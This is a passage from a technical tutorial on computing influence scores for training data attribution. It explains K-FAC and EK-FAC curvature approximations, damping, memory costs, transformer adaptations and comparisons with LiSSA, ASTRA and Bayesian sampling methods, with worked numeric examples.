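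It isn't always obvious which matrix a piece of software computes. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC for either kind of label, but its pseudocode uses real labels. It also uses the name "generalized Gauss-Newton" for the matrix built from real labels, whereas *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, lists the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher as separate approximations of the Hessian. The developers of Bergson, an open-source attribution library, recorded on GitHub that their code had swapped the options for real and sampled labels, a mistake that causes no error message. They added a test that compares the estimate with the exact Fisher matrix of a toy model for both kinds of label.

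### Collecting two small matrices per layer

A linear layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs multiplies its input vector $a$ by a $P\times M$ weight matrix $W$. If the layer has a bias, we append a constant 1 to $a$. Let $g$ be the pseudo-gradient with respect to the layer's output before any nonlinear function is applied. The weight from input $j$ to output $i$ has gradient $g_ia_j$, so the gradient of the whole matrix is the outer product $ga^{\top}$.

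The exact curvature of this layer contains the average $\mathbb{E}[g_ia_j\,g_ka_l]$ for every pair of weights. K-FAC replaces it with the product of two averages, $\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]\,\mathbb{E}[g_ig_k]$. Only two small matrices are then needed:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\qquad G_\ell\approx A\otimes S$$

$A$ is $M\times M$ and $S$ is $P\times P$. The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ replaces each entry $A_{jl}$ with the block $A_{jl}S$. The resulting matrix has $MP$ rows and $MP$ columns, but it never has to be written out. The sample should contain more input vectors than the layer has inputs, because otherwise $A$ has zero eigenvalues that are due only to the lack of data.

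This step makes two assumptions. One is that layers are independent, so all entries of $G$ linking weights in different layers are set to zero. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) explains that these entries are large when two layers move the model's outputs in similar ways. For example, a network might multiply the input 1 by a weight $w_1$ and then by a weight $w_2$, both equal to 1, and have the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. A small increase in either weight changes the output by the same amount, so all four entries of $G$ are 1. If the query gradient and the training gradient are both $(1,1)$ and damping is very light, the score is about 1. Setting the cross-layer entries to zero raises it to about 2, because each layer is then treated as though it had to produce the whole change by itself.

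Hong and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that cross-layer entries become relatively small as the number of output classes grows. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. But the results cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about deep transformers.

The other assumption is that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that this can fail because weights whose inputs are rarely active may also rarely receive large gradients. Suppose a layer has a single weight and two equally likely (input, output gradient) pairs, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The weight's gradient is $1\times2=2$ in one case and $2\times1=2$ in the other, so the true curvature is $2^2=4$. But $A$ and $S$ are both $(1+4)/2=2.5$, so K-FAC's estimate is $2.5\times2.5=6.25$.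 Scores are divided by the curvature, so they come out at 64% of the correct value.

If the pairs were $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ instead, $A$ and $S$ would still be 2.5 and K-FAC would still give 6.25, but the true curvature would be $(1+16)/2=8.5$. K-FAC can therefore overestimate or underestimate the curvature, and we can't tell which from $A$ and $S$ alone.

### Re-estimating the eigenvalues

Next, we compute the eigendecompositions $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^{\top}$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^{\top}$, with eigenvectors in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. The Kronecker product of an eigenvector of $A$ and an eigenvector of $S$ is an eigenvector of $A\otimes S$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. K-FAC thus derives all $MP$ eigenvalues of the layer from only the $M+P$ eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$.

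EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and measures the eigenvalues directly. A second pass over the data samples labels again and computes the pseudo-gradient $D$ of the weight matrix for each example. Rotating $D$ into the coordinates of the eigenvectors, squaring every entry and averaging over examples gives

$$\Lambda=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_S^{\top}DQ_A)^2\big],$$

where the square applies to each entry separately. The result has one eigenvalue for each weight, arranged in a $P\times M$ matrix. In the single-weight example there is nothing to rotate, and the mean squared gradient is 4. The correction restores the true curvature.

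Each example's gradient along an eigenvector has to be squared before averaging over examples. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −3 have a mean square of 9, but their gradients add up to zero. Ordinary training code adds up the gradients of a batch, so it has to be changed for this pass. Estimating the eigenvalues also takes a reasonable amount of data. If the gradient along an eigenvector is normally distributed, the standard error of its mean square is about 1.4% with 10,000 examples.

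George and colleagues proved that, with the eigenvectors fixed, these eigenvalues bring the approximation as close as possible to $G_\ell$. They measured distance by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. Rotating both matrices into the coordinates of the eigenvectors doesn't change this distance, and the approximation is diagonal in those coordinates. The mean squared gradients are the diagonal entries of the true matrix there, so using them as eigenvalues makes the two diagonals match exactly. The errors off the diagonal remain because the eigenvalues don't affect those entries.

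The proof covers only the approximation to $G$, but influence depends on the inverse of $G$. As George and colleagues note, a better approximation to $G$ doesn't guarantee a more accurate product with the inverse. For example, mistaking an eigenvalue of 100 for 101 adds as much to the Frobenius error as mistaking an eigenvalue of 1 for 2, but the first mistake changes the matching eigenvalue of the inverse by about 0.0001 and the second changes it by 0.5.

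### Why the repair is only partial

When there is more than one weight, the eigenvectors can be wrong, and the second pass does not change them. This error cannot occur with a single weight, because there is only one direction.

Consider a layer with two inputs and one output. Its input is $(2,1)$ or $(2,-1)$ with equal probability, and the output gradient is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Then

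$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\frac{9+1}{2}=5,\qquad A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradients of the two weights are $(6,3)$ in the first case and $(2,-1)$ in the second. Averaging their outer products gives the exact curvature:

$$G_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}20&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ are the two coordinate axes, and K-FAC already has the right values along them, 20 and 5, so the second pass changes nothing. The two entries of 8 are still missing. They are nonzero because the larger gradient always comes with the input $(2,1)$, whereas K-FAC assumes that gradients and inputs are independent.

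The missing entries change the scores. Let the query gradient be $(1,1)$, and let two training examples have the gradients $(6,3)$ and $(2,-1)$. Without damping, the scores are:

| Training gradient | Score with exact curvature | Score with EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (2, −1) | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The signs are correct, but two effects of equal size now differ by a factor of nine. Hong and colleagues similarly note that EK-FAC rescales the coordinates but would also have to rotate them to recover the lost interactions. In their experiments on small networks, however, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused more error than any of the other approximations, and EK-FAC corrects those eigenvalues.

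### Applying the damped inverse

EK-FAC makes damping easy to add. Write $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$ for the eigenvectors of the layer. Because $QQ^{\top}=I$, adding $\lambda I$ to the matrix is the same as adding $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue, and the inverse is

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda)^{-1}\,Q^{\top},$$

with the entries of $\Lambda+\lambda$ placed along a diagonal. $Q$ itself has $MP$ rows and columns, so it must not be formed. The identity $(X\otimes Y)\,\mathrm{vec}(V)=\mathrm{vec}(YVX^{\top})$ avoids this, where $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector.

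Let $V$ be the query gradient for the layer, in the same $P\times M$ shape as the weights. Multiplying by $Q^{\top}=Q_A^{\top}\otimes Q_S^{\top}$ turns it into $Q_S^{\top}VQ_A$, which is the gradient in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. Each entry is then divided by its own damped eigenvalue. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates the result back:

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}V\;\approx\;Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top}$$

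The division is elementwise. Grosse and colleagues print this formula with each eigenvector matrix transposed, although they define $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ with eigenvectors in the columns, as here. That version is correct only if the eigenvectors are in the rows. Most numerical libraries return them in columns, so code copied from the paper would rotate the gradient into the wrong coordinates. It would do so without raising an error, because both matrices are square.

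Without damping, plain K-FAC has a shorter formula, $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. The inverse of the damped matrix $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is not a Kronecker product, so exact damping requires the eigenvectors even without EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction.

Grosse and colleagues set the damping separately for each layer, to 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. Rotation preserves the length of a gradient, so this mean equals the mean squared pseudo-gradient per weight. The damping therefore adapts to the layer's scale. If all the layer's gradients double, its eigenvalues and damping both quadruple. In the two-input example, the mean eigenvalue is 12.5, so $\lambda$ is 1.25. Damping raises the curvatures from 20 and 5 to 21.25 and 6.25, which lowers the first component of the result by 6% and the second by 20%.

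Damping has a larger effect when a few eigenvalues are much bigger than the rest. If one eigenvalue is 1,000 and 99 others are 1, their mean is 11 and $\lambda$ is 1.1. Damping hardly affects the large eigenvalue but reduces the contributions of the other 99 directions by more than half. Trying several values of $\lambda$ takes little work because the factors don't need refitting.

The final step is to take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example. These gradients use the real labels, since the question is what the model learned from the actual data. Sampled labels are only for estimating curvature. For a language model, the query gradient comes from the loss on the completion, with the prompt serving only as context. Because layers are treated as independent, the score is a sum of one term per layer:

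$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z)\;\approx\;\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\ell L(q)^{\top}(G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\nabla_\ell L(z)$$

The assumption made to save computation also lets us see how much each layer contributes to a score. No layer's term includes effects that depend on two layers changing together.

### Memory and computation

For each layer, EK-FAC stores two eigenvector matrices with $M^2$ and $P^2$ entries, and $MP$ eigenvalues. Relative to the layer's own $MP$ weights, ignoring the bias, this comes to

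$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. The formula gives $0.25+4+1=5.25$ numbers per weight, or 352 million in total, which take up 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The eigenvector matrix for the outputs takes up three quarters of this. The layer's exact curvature block would have about $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries and take up 18 million gigabytes.

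The ratio depends only on the layer's shape. It is lowest, at 3, for a square layer and rises quickly as the layer becomes more elongated. A final layer with 1,000 inputs and an output for each of 50,000 tokens would need 51 times its own size. For a model with a billion weights in layers of 4,096 by 16,384, the factors need 21 gigabytes on top of the model itself, although the layers can be processed one at a time.

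The eigendecompositions take on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations, which is $4.5\times10^{12}$ for the example layer. Inverting the layer's exact block would take about $3\times10^{23}$. George and colleagues, who used EK-FAC for optimization, spread this work out by updating the eigenvectors only occasionally and the eigenvalues at every step. Attribution requires computing each only once.

Applying the inverse to a query takes four matrix multiplications, or $2MP(M+P)$ multiplications of single numbers. Running one token forwards and backwards through the layer takes about $3MP$. For the example layer, one query therefore requires about as much computation as training on 14,000 tokens, or 27 sequences of 512 tokens. When the training set is large, most of the computation goes into the training gradients.

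### Adapting the method to transformers

Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC for networks in which each weight matrix acts once per example. In a transformer, a weight matrix acts on every token of a sequence, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token, and the curvature depends on how these outer products are correlated. For example, if each of 512 tokens contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to the gradient along some direction with equal probability, the mean square of their sum is 512 when the contributions are independent and $512^2$, or 262,144, when they are always equal.

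Grosse and colleagues think that directions probably differ in how correlated they are across tokens, so a single correction factor would probably not be enough. Directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while those related to a text's topic may be correlated throughout the text. Earlier extensions of K-FAC to convolutional and recurrent networks made further assumptions about such correlations, but Grosse and colleagues were not sure those assumptions would suit transformers.

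Grosse and colleagues use the eigenvalue correction to account for correlations between tokens. They first compute $A$ and $S$, which determine the eigenvectors, as though every token were a separate example. In the second pass, they sum the gradient over the whole sequence before squaring, so each eigenvalue includes the correlations between tokens along its direction. The correction therefore matters more here than in the networks for which K-FAC was designed, where it only has to account for the dependence between inputs and gradients. They acknowledge that the method still loses correlations that don't line up with the eigenvectors.

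Sequences of different lengths cause errors in practice. Software pads the shorter ones to fill a batch, and neither the padding nor the last token, which has no successor to predict, should count towards the curvature. According to the record on GitHub, Bergson's developers found that padding had added meaningless inputs to $A$ and that zero gradients at these positions had lowered the average in $S$. Padding positions had also received sampled labels, which produced false gradients. In one test, a trace that should not have depended on how sequences were batched came out 27% too low. EK-FAC uses only the eigenvectors of $S$, so multiplying $S$ by a constant would do no harm, but false inputs and gradients also change the eigenvectors.

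Grosse and colleagues also limited their calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held the attention layers, embeddings and other parameters fixed. Their scores therefore estimate how the output would change if only the MLP weights could respond to a change in the data. They say they did this partly for simplicity and partly because MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters. In a standard design with an MLP four times as wide as the rest of the network, these layers have twice as many weights as the attention layers. Earlier research had also traced factual knowledge to MLP layers. Grosse and colleagues accept that they probably missed some influence that passes through the other parameters.

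The largest models needed a further block-diagonal approximation within each layer, because even the factors took up too much memory. This approximation divides a layer's weights into groups and ignores the curvature between groups. Splitting the $16{,}384\times16{,}384$ factor of the example layer into four equal blocks, for instance, would reduce it from 268 million entries to 67 million, and the total overhead from 5.25 to 2.25 times the layer's size. It would also add the assumption that gradients at outputs in different blocks are uncorrelated.

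### What current software does

Kronfluence is a PyTorch library for computing influence with K-FAC and EK-FAC. Its PyPI page refers to Grosse and colleagues for the method and lists two supported kinds of layer, linear and two-dimensional convolutional. Support for linear layers is enough to include attention, because an attention layer computes its queries, keys, values and outputs with four weight matrices, each of which multiplies one token's vector at a time, as an MLP matrix does. The algorithm could therefore have covered attention, but Grosse and colleagues chose to leave it out.

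EK-FAC can still miss a layer because of how the model is coded. *Simple Influence*, a small reference implementation on GitHub, collects EK-FAC statistics only for layers built from standard PyTorch components. Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 uses its own class for linear layers, so the library's example code replaces those layers with standard ones before fitting. Users should check the list of included layers, because a score computed from only half the layers looks no different from a complete one.

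*Simple Influence* runs on a single graphics processor and recommends Kronfluence for larger jobs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kronfluence can use several processors, either by copying the model to each or by dividing it among them. It also says Kronfluence can handle models up to the size of LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues present as a library for language models with billions of parameters, added EK-FAC in January 2026 and offers it as a ready-made pipeline. Its tests cover the output matrices of attention layers as well as MLP matrices. Users can exclude layers by name, for instance to reproduce the MLP-only setting. Bergson's programming reference also describes an option to split an attention layer's gradients by head (heads are the parallel units that make up the layer), so that users can examine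 which heads a training example affected.

There is less guidance on damping. Bergson's documentation page *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* mentions the damping factor $\lambda$ as a usual setting but doesn't recommend a value. A fixed number copied from another project can be far too large or too small, because the eigenvalues depend on how the loss is defined. Averaging the loss over 512 tokens instead of summing it divides every gradient by 512 and every eigenvalue by 262,144, so a $\lambda$ that was negligible before could outweigh all the curvature. Setting $\lambda$ relative to the mean eigenvalue, as Grosse and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Bergson sums the loss by default, as the Fisher calculation requires.

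*Simple Influence* can also derive the damping from the training schedule, using SOURCE, a method that approximates the effect of an example over successive stages of training. With a single stage, SOURCE reduces to EK-FAC with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is the average learning rate and $K$ the number of updates. For example, 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 give $\lambda=0.1$. After $K$ steps, gradient descent has covered a fraction of about $1-e^{-\eta Kh}$ of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature $h$. This fraction is about 63% when $h=\lambda$. Damping of this size therefore suppresses the directions in which training had made little progress and leaves those in which it had nearly finished almost unchanged.

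## How much accuracy each curvature approximation costs

EK-FAC makes several approximations. Comparing its final scores with the results of retraining measures their combined effect but doesn't show which of them caused the error. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by comparing EK-FAC with solvers that avoid some of its assumptions, and by adding the approximations one at a time in networks small enough that the curvature can be computed exactly.

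### EK-FAC against an iterative solver

Koh and Liang computed influence with LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm), which assumes nothing about the structure of $G$. It relies on the geometric series $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, which holds for any number $a$ between 0 and 2 and has an equivalent for matrices. The derivation in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* turns this series into a rule for improving an estimate $v$ of the inverse curvature times the query gradient:

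$$v_{k+1}=v_k+\alpha\big[\nabla L(q)-(G+\lambda I)v_k\big]$$

The bracket is the amount by which the current estimate fails to solve the equation. When it reaches zero, $v$ is the exact answer. Each step estimates $Gv_k$ from a small batch of training examples, which makes the result noisy, so LiSSA averages several runs.

The step size $\alpha$ must be smaller than one over the largest damped eigenvalue, which makes progress slow wherever the loss is flat. With curvatures of 100 and 1, no damping, and $\alpha=0.009$, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.1 in the steep direction and by 0.991 in the flat one. The error falls to 1% of its starting value after two steps in the steep direction and after about 510 in the flat one.

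Stopping early has nearly the same effect as damping. After $J$ steps from zero, the result is close to what the exact inverse would give with $1/(\alpha J)$ added to $\lambda$. In the example, stopping after 50 steps has about the same effect as adding 2.2 to the damping, and the flat direction reaches only 36% of its correct value. Public code often starts from the query gradient instead of zero, so the scores begin as gradient dot products and change only gradually.

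To validate EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared it with LiSSA on several small datasets and a language model with 810 million parameters. For each of 10 outputs to attribute, they correlated the estimated influences of 500 training points with the PBRF, which adjusts the trained model for one example while holding it close to its current weights and outputs. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC's inverse product was also orders of magnitude faster, because LiSSA has to run again for every output while EK-FAC fits its factors once.

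Like any comparison with the PBRF, this one tests the solver, not agreement with retraining. A method that matches LiSSA may still differ from the exact inverse, because LiSSA may not have converged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* cites some public comparisons in which influence scores from LiSSA did worse than plain dot products.

### Adding the approximations one at a time

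Hong and colleagues compared five curvature matrices against retraining. They started from the exact Hessian, replaced it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, removed the entries that link different layers, and approximated each layer's block first with EK-FAC, then with K-FAC.

Computing exact Hessians requires very small models, so the networks had fewer than 10,000 parameters and were trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers used tanh activations because, in a network with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops is zero within each layer. Gauss-Newton would then have looked more accurate than it is in general. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each, 5,000 in all, so seed noise in their LDS values is low by the standards of the field.

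They also measured how well each approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ undoes the true Hessian, averaging this quantity over training gradients $v$:

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v-v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

If the true curvature along some direction is $h$ and the approximation gives $\hat h$, that direction contributes $(h/\hat h-1)^2$ to the error measure. Underestimates dominate this measure, because a tenfold underestimate contributes 81 and a tenfold overestimate contributes only 0.81.

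The table below gives the results for networks of depth 8 and width 16 after different amounts of training. Each column breaks down the total change from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, in per cent.

| Approximation added | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton for Hessian | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
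| No cross-layer entries | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| EK-FAC for exact blocks | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| K-FAC for EK-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

The figures in the LDS column must be shares of the total loss, because they add up to 100 in every setting tested, but Hong and colleagues describe the 71.6 as a drop in percentage points. A drop of 71.6 points would make the scores almost worthless, whereas 71.6% of a small loss may hardly matter. After 1,000 epochs the five methods had similar LDS values, so the total loss behind the last column is fairly small.

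Shallower networks, also 16 units wide and trained for 100 epochs, gave a different breakdown:

| Approximation added | Error, depth 1 | LDS loss, depth 1 | Error, depth 4 | LDS loss, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton for Hessian | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| No cross-layer entries | 6.6 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| EK-FAC for exact blocks | 28.5 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 11.7 |
| K-FAC for EK-FAC | 64.8 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 23.6 |

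More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS, with the exact Hessian scoring highest and K-FAC lowest. This was not guaranteed, because the influence function is itself an approximation, and a more accurate inverse could have computed the wrong quantity more precisely.

However, the size of an approximation's error poorly predicts how much it harms attribution. In the two tables, the two Kronecker steps account for 85% to 93% of the error but 15% to 79% of the LDS loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of both the error and the LDS loss. Their figures support this for the error in most settings, but those eigenvalues never account for more than 46% of the LDS loss.

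They also trained networks of depth 1 with 32, 64 and 128 units. On a simple average over all eight settings, K-FAC's eigenvalues account for 31% of the LDS loss, the missing cross-layer entries for 29%, the Gauss-Newton matrix for 24% and the eigenvectors that EK-FAC keeps for 15%. This average is crude because the total loss differs between settings. Still, K-FAC's eigenvalues are the only one of the four sources that accounts for at least 17% of the loss in every setting.

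Training length affects how much accuracy Gauss-Newton loses, because the term it omits is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. That slope is large while the model fits its data badly and shrinks as the fit improves. After 10 epochs, omitting the term caused most of the reduction in LDS. The exact Hessian did best at that point, even though the researchers kept its negative eigenvalues, which are supposed to make it unsuitable. Gauss-Newton is the correct matrix for the PBRF in a half-trained model, but it is evidently not always the best one for predicting the results of retraining.

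As the networks got deeper, the cross-layer curvature grew strongly and the Kronecker eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. This growth goes against the theoretical argument that cross-layer curvature can be neglected in classifiers, although that argument depends on having many classes and these networks had ten.

In one case, after 10 epochs, EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS than the exact blocks it approximates, which is why the table shows −2.3. This is probably noise, because the network was deep and still early in training, and Hong and colleagues warn of wide intervals under both conditions.

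None of these experiments used damping. Hong and colleagues thought that adding the same $\lambda$ to every matrix would bias the comparison, so they discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value and inverted the rest. This rule multiplies the gradient component for an eigenvalue of 0.00011 by about 9,100 but removes the component for an eigenvalue of 0.00009. Small errors in the eigenvalues can therefore have an enormous effect, and the researchers did not test other thresholds. With ordinary damping, eigenvalue correction might matter less than it did here. The experiments also included no convolutional networks or transformers.

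### Correcting EK-FAC with the true curvature

ASTRA, the method introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combines EK-FAC with LiSSA's iterations. If $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation to $G$, the update is

$$v_{k+1}=v_k+\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla L(q)-(G+\lambda I)v_k\big].$$

ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves on it. Its updates still use the true Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated from batches, so they converge towards the exact answer. EK-FAC only sets how far to move in each direction, allowing large steps where the loss is flat, where LiSSA spends most of its time.

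The earlier example of a two-input layer, where EK-FAC missed the off-diagonal curvature, shows the effect. With $\alpha=0.5$ and no damping, ASTRA corrects the scores of the two training gradients as follows:

| Steps after EK-FAC | Score of (6, 3) | Score of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.540 | −0.140 |
| 2 | 0.504 | −0.176 |
| 10 | 0.500 | −0.361 |
| 40 | 0.500 | −0.494 |
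| Exact | 0.500 | −0.500 |

The second example's score improves slowly because it depends on a direction in which EK-FAC overestimates the curvature fivefold, which makes the steps in that direction too short.

The researchers tested ASTRA on two regression datasets, on subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. With a single model, its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised this to 0.6. The gain was largest for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position.

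On FashionMNIST, most of the benefit of a better inverse appeared only after averaging. The researchers think randomness between training runs was the main source of error there, so improving the inverse could not help much until averaging had reduced it.

ASTRA needed 200 extra iterations per query, or 300 for GPT-2. On the MNIST subset, with batches of 256, that is 51,200 examples, or about eight passes through the 6,144 training images. For GPT-2, with batches of 16, it was about one pass through the 4,656 training sequences. The number of iterations need not grow with the training set, so they should cover a smaller fraction of a large corpus. But every query needs its own iterations, whereas EK-FAC can apply its stored factors to hundreds of queries with very little extra computation.

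Plain LiSSA was slower and harder to tune than ASTRA. Its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, and its LDS was very sensitive to the choice. ASTRA worked with a step size of 0.01 on all four and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

### Flat directions and the choice of damping

To find which directions the accuracy comes from, the same researchers used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to split the parameter space by curvature. They first computed influence scores from only the directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, then lowered the threshold in tenfold steps to 0.00001. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the LDS rose substantially as they included flatter directions. The steep directions converged early, and later iterations improved the scores mainly through changes in the flat ones.

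Damping suppresses these flat directions. With $\lambda=0.0052$, the value the researchers used in their main MNIST experiments, a direction with curvature 0.001 keeps 16% of its undamped weight. With $\lambda=0.1$ it keeps 1%. The researchers had to lower $\lambda$ to 0.0001 to see any contribution from flat directions.

The damping values for the main experiments were calculated from the training schedule by applying SOURCE's rule to each stage of training, and they ranged from 0.0009 to 0.1. Two of the experiments used the same network architecture and the same number of FashionMNIST images, but no single value would have suited both. Their values differed by a factor of about 20 because one model trained for 20 epochs, while the other trained on partly random labels for only three epochs at a lower learning rate.

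EK-FAC's best damping may also differ from that of an exact solver. Its errors do the most harm in flat directions, where computing a score means dividing by a small eigenvalue that may be wrong. More damping limits that harm but also removes some real signal. The comparison with ASTRA used the same $\lambda$ for both methods without tuning it for either, so some of ASTRA's advantage might disappear if EK-FAC had its own best value. There is little evidence on this, because Hong and colleagues used no damping and the main ASTRA experiments used one value per dataset.

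### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* estimates influence without any curvature matrix. It makes many slightly different copies of the trained model by running gradient descent with added noise, while a pull of strength $\gamma$ keeps the weights near their trained values. For each copy, it records the loss on the query and on each training example. With the sign convention used here, an example's score is the covariance between its loss and the query's, so an example is helpful if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

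This works because the noise moves the weights furthest where the loss is flat. Suppose a model has one weight and the summed training loss has curvature 4. The weight then has a variance of $1/4$. If the losses of the query and the training example have slopes of 2 and 3, their covariance is $2\times3/4=1.5$, which is also the influence score. For models with many weights, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. The covariance also includes higher-order effects that the influence function omits.

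The researchers compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, varying how many training images they attributed to and retrained on. EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS on the larger sets, and the Bayesian method had a higher one on the smaller sets. They repeated the whole experiment, including the retraining and both sets of scores, five times with new seeds, and the difference on the larger sets was within the error bars. The bars show the standard error of the five runs, so the standard deviation of single EK-FAC runs is more than twice as large. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC did better in a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, which the researchers put down to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

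A method without EK-FAC's structural assumptions thus did no better than EK-FAC overall, even though ASTRA greatly outperformed EK-FAC on the same kind of network. The most likely explanation is that sampling errors reduce accuracy about as much as the Kronecker structure does. This is only a rough inference, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image model. On the largest Pythia models, which have billions of parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, but that test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, and did not check accuracy by retraining. With so few sequences, EK-FAC spends most of its time fitting its factors. The Bayesian method runs every training example through every sampled copy of the model, and the test used 2,000 copies. At that rate, a million training sequences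 would take two billion forward passes, whereas EK-FAC needs one gradient per sequence.

### Does eigenvalue correction help?

Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC beat K-FAC in all their settings, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also describes the eigenvalue correction as an improvement in practice. But Sindlinger and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the correction "does not clearly improve attribution" in their experience, and they used plain K-FAC for their main experiments on GPT-2-type models.

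Hong and colleagues predicted the outputs of retrained networks, while Sindlinger and colleagues looked for training sentences with a known property. Sindlinger and colleagues used shortened gradients and one training seed, and they scaled every gradient to the same magnitude after applying the inverse curvature, which removes some errors in size. The LDS depends on how a method weights the whole training set, but a method can rank the right sentences near the top without weighting the rest correctly.

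Damping may also explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier single-weight example, K-FAC's score is 64% of EK-FAC's without damping, 86% with a damping of 10, and 98% with a damping of 100. The correction therefore makes less difference as damping increases. Hong and colleagues used no damping, so their experiments probably show the correction at its most useful.

Text length could matter too, because the correction also accounts for correlations between tokens. Without it, the curvature estimate can be too low by a factor of up to 512 for a 512-token sequence, but only up to 20 for a 20-token sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with sentences, so their result is weak evidence against using the correction on long documents. The correction takes only one more pass over a sample of the data, so leaving it on is the safer choice.

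### What to vary first

Damping is the first thing to vary because it strongly affects the scores and is easy to change. Grosse and colleagues' setting of 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue is a sensible starting point, and values ten times smaller and ten times larger are worth trying too. If the same training examples rank highest at all three settings, the exact value hardly matters for that query.

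If the rankings change, the user needs evidence from retraining to choose between them, perhaps from a smaller model or a short fine-tuning run. Agreement with the PBRF does not help, since it tends to rise with damping anyway.

The next step is to run an iterative correction such as ASTRA on a few queries. If the rankings change a lot, EK-FAC's structure is distorting the scores, which is most likely in convolutional networks. If the rankings barely change, a better inverse is not worth the computation, and averaging the scores over several separately trained models is more likely to help.

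## Computing TRAK scores, step by step

TRAK uses several models. For each one, we linearize the network's output, which turns training into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. We project each gradient to $k$ numbers to keep the computation manageable, then apply a formula that estimates the effect of deleting one observation from a logistic regression. Finally, we average the results over the models and set the smallest scores to zero.

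### From a network to a logistic regression

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $z$. TRAK attributes the log-odds of that label instead of the loss:

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

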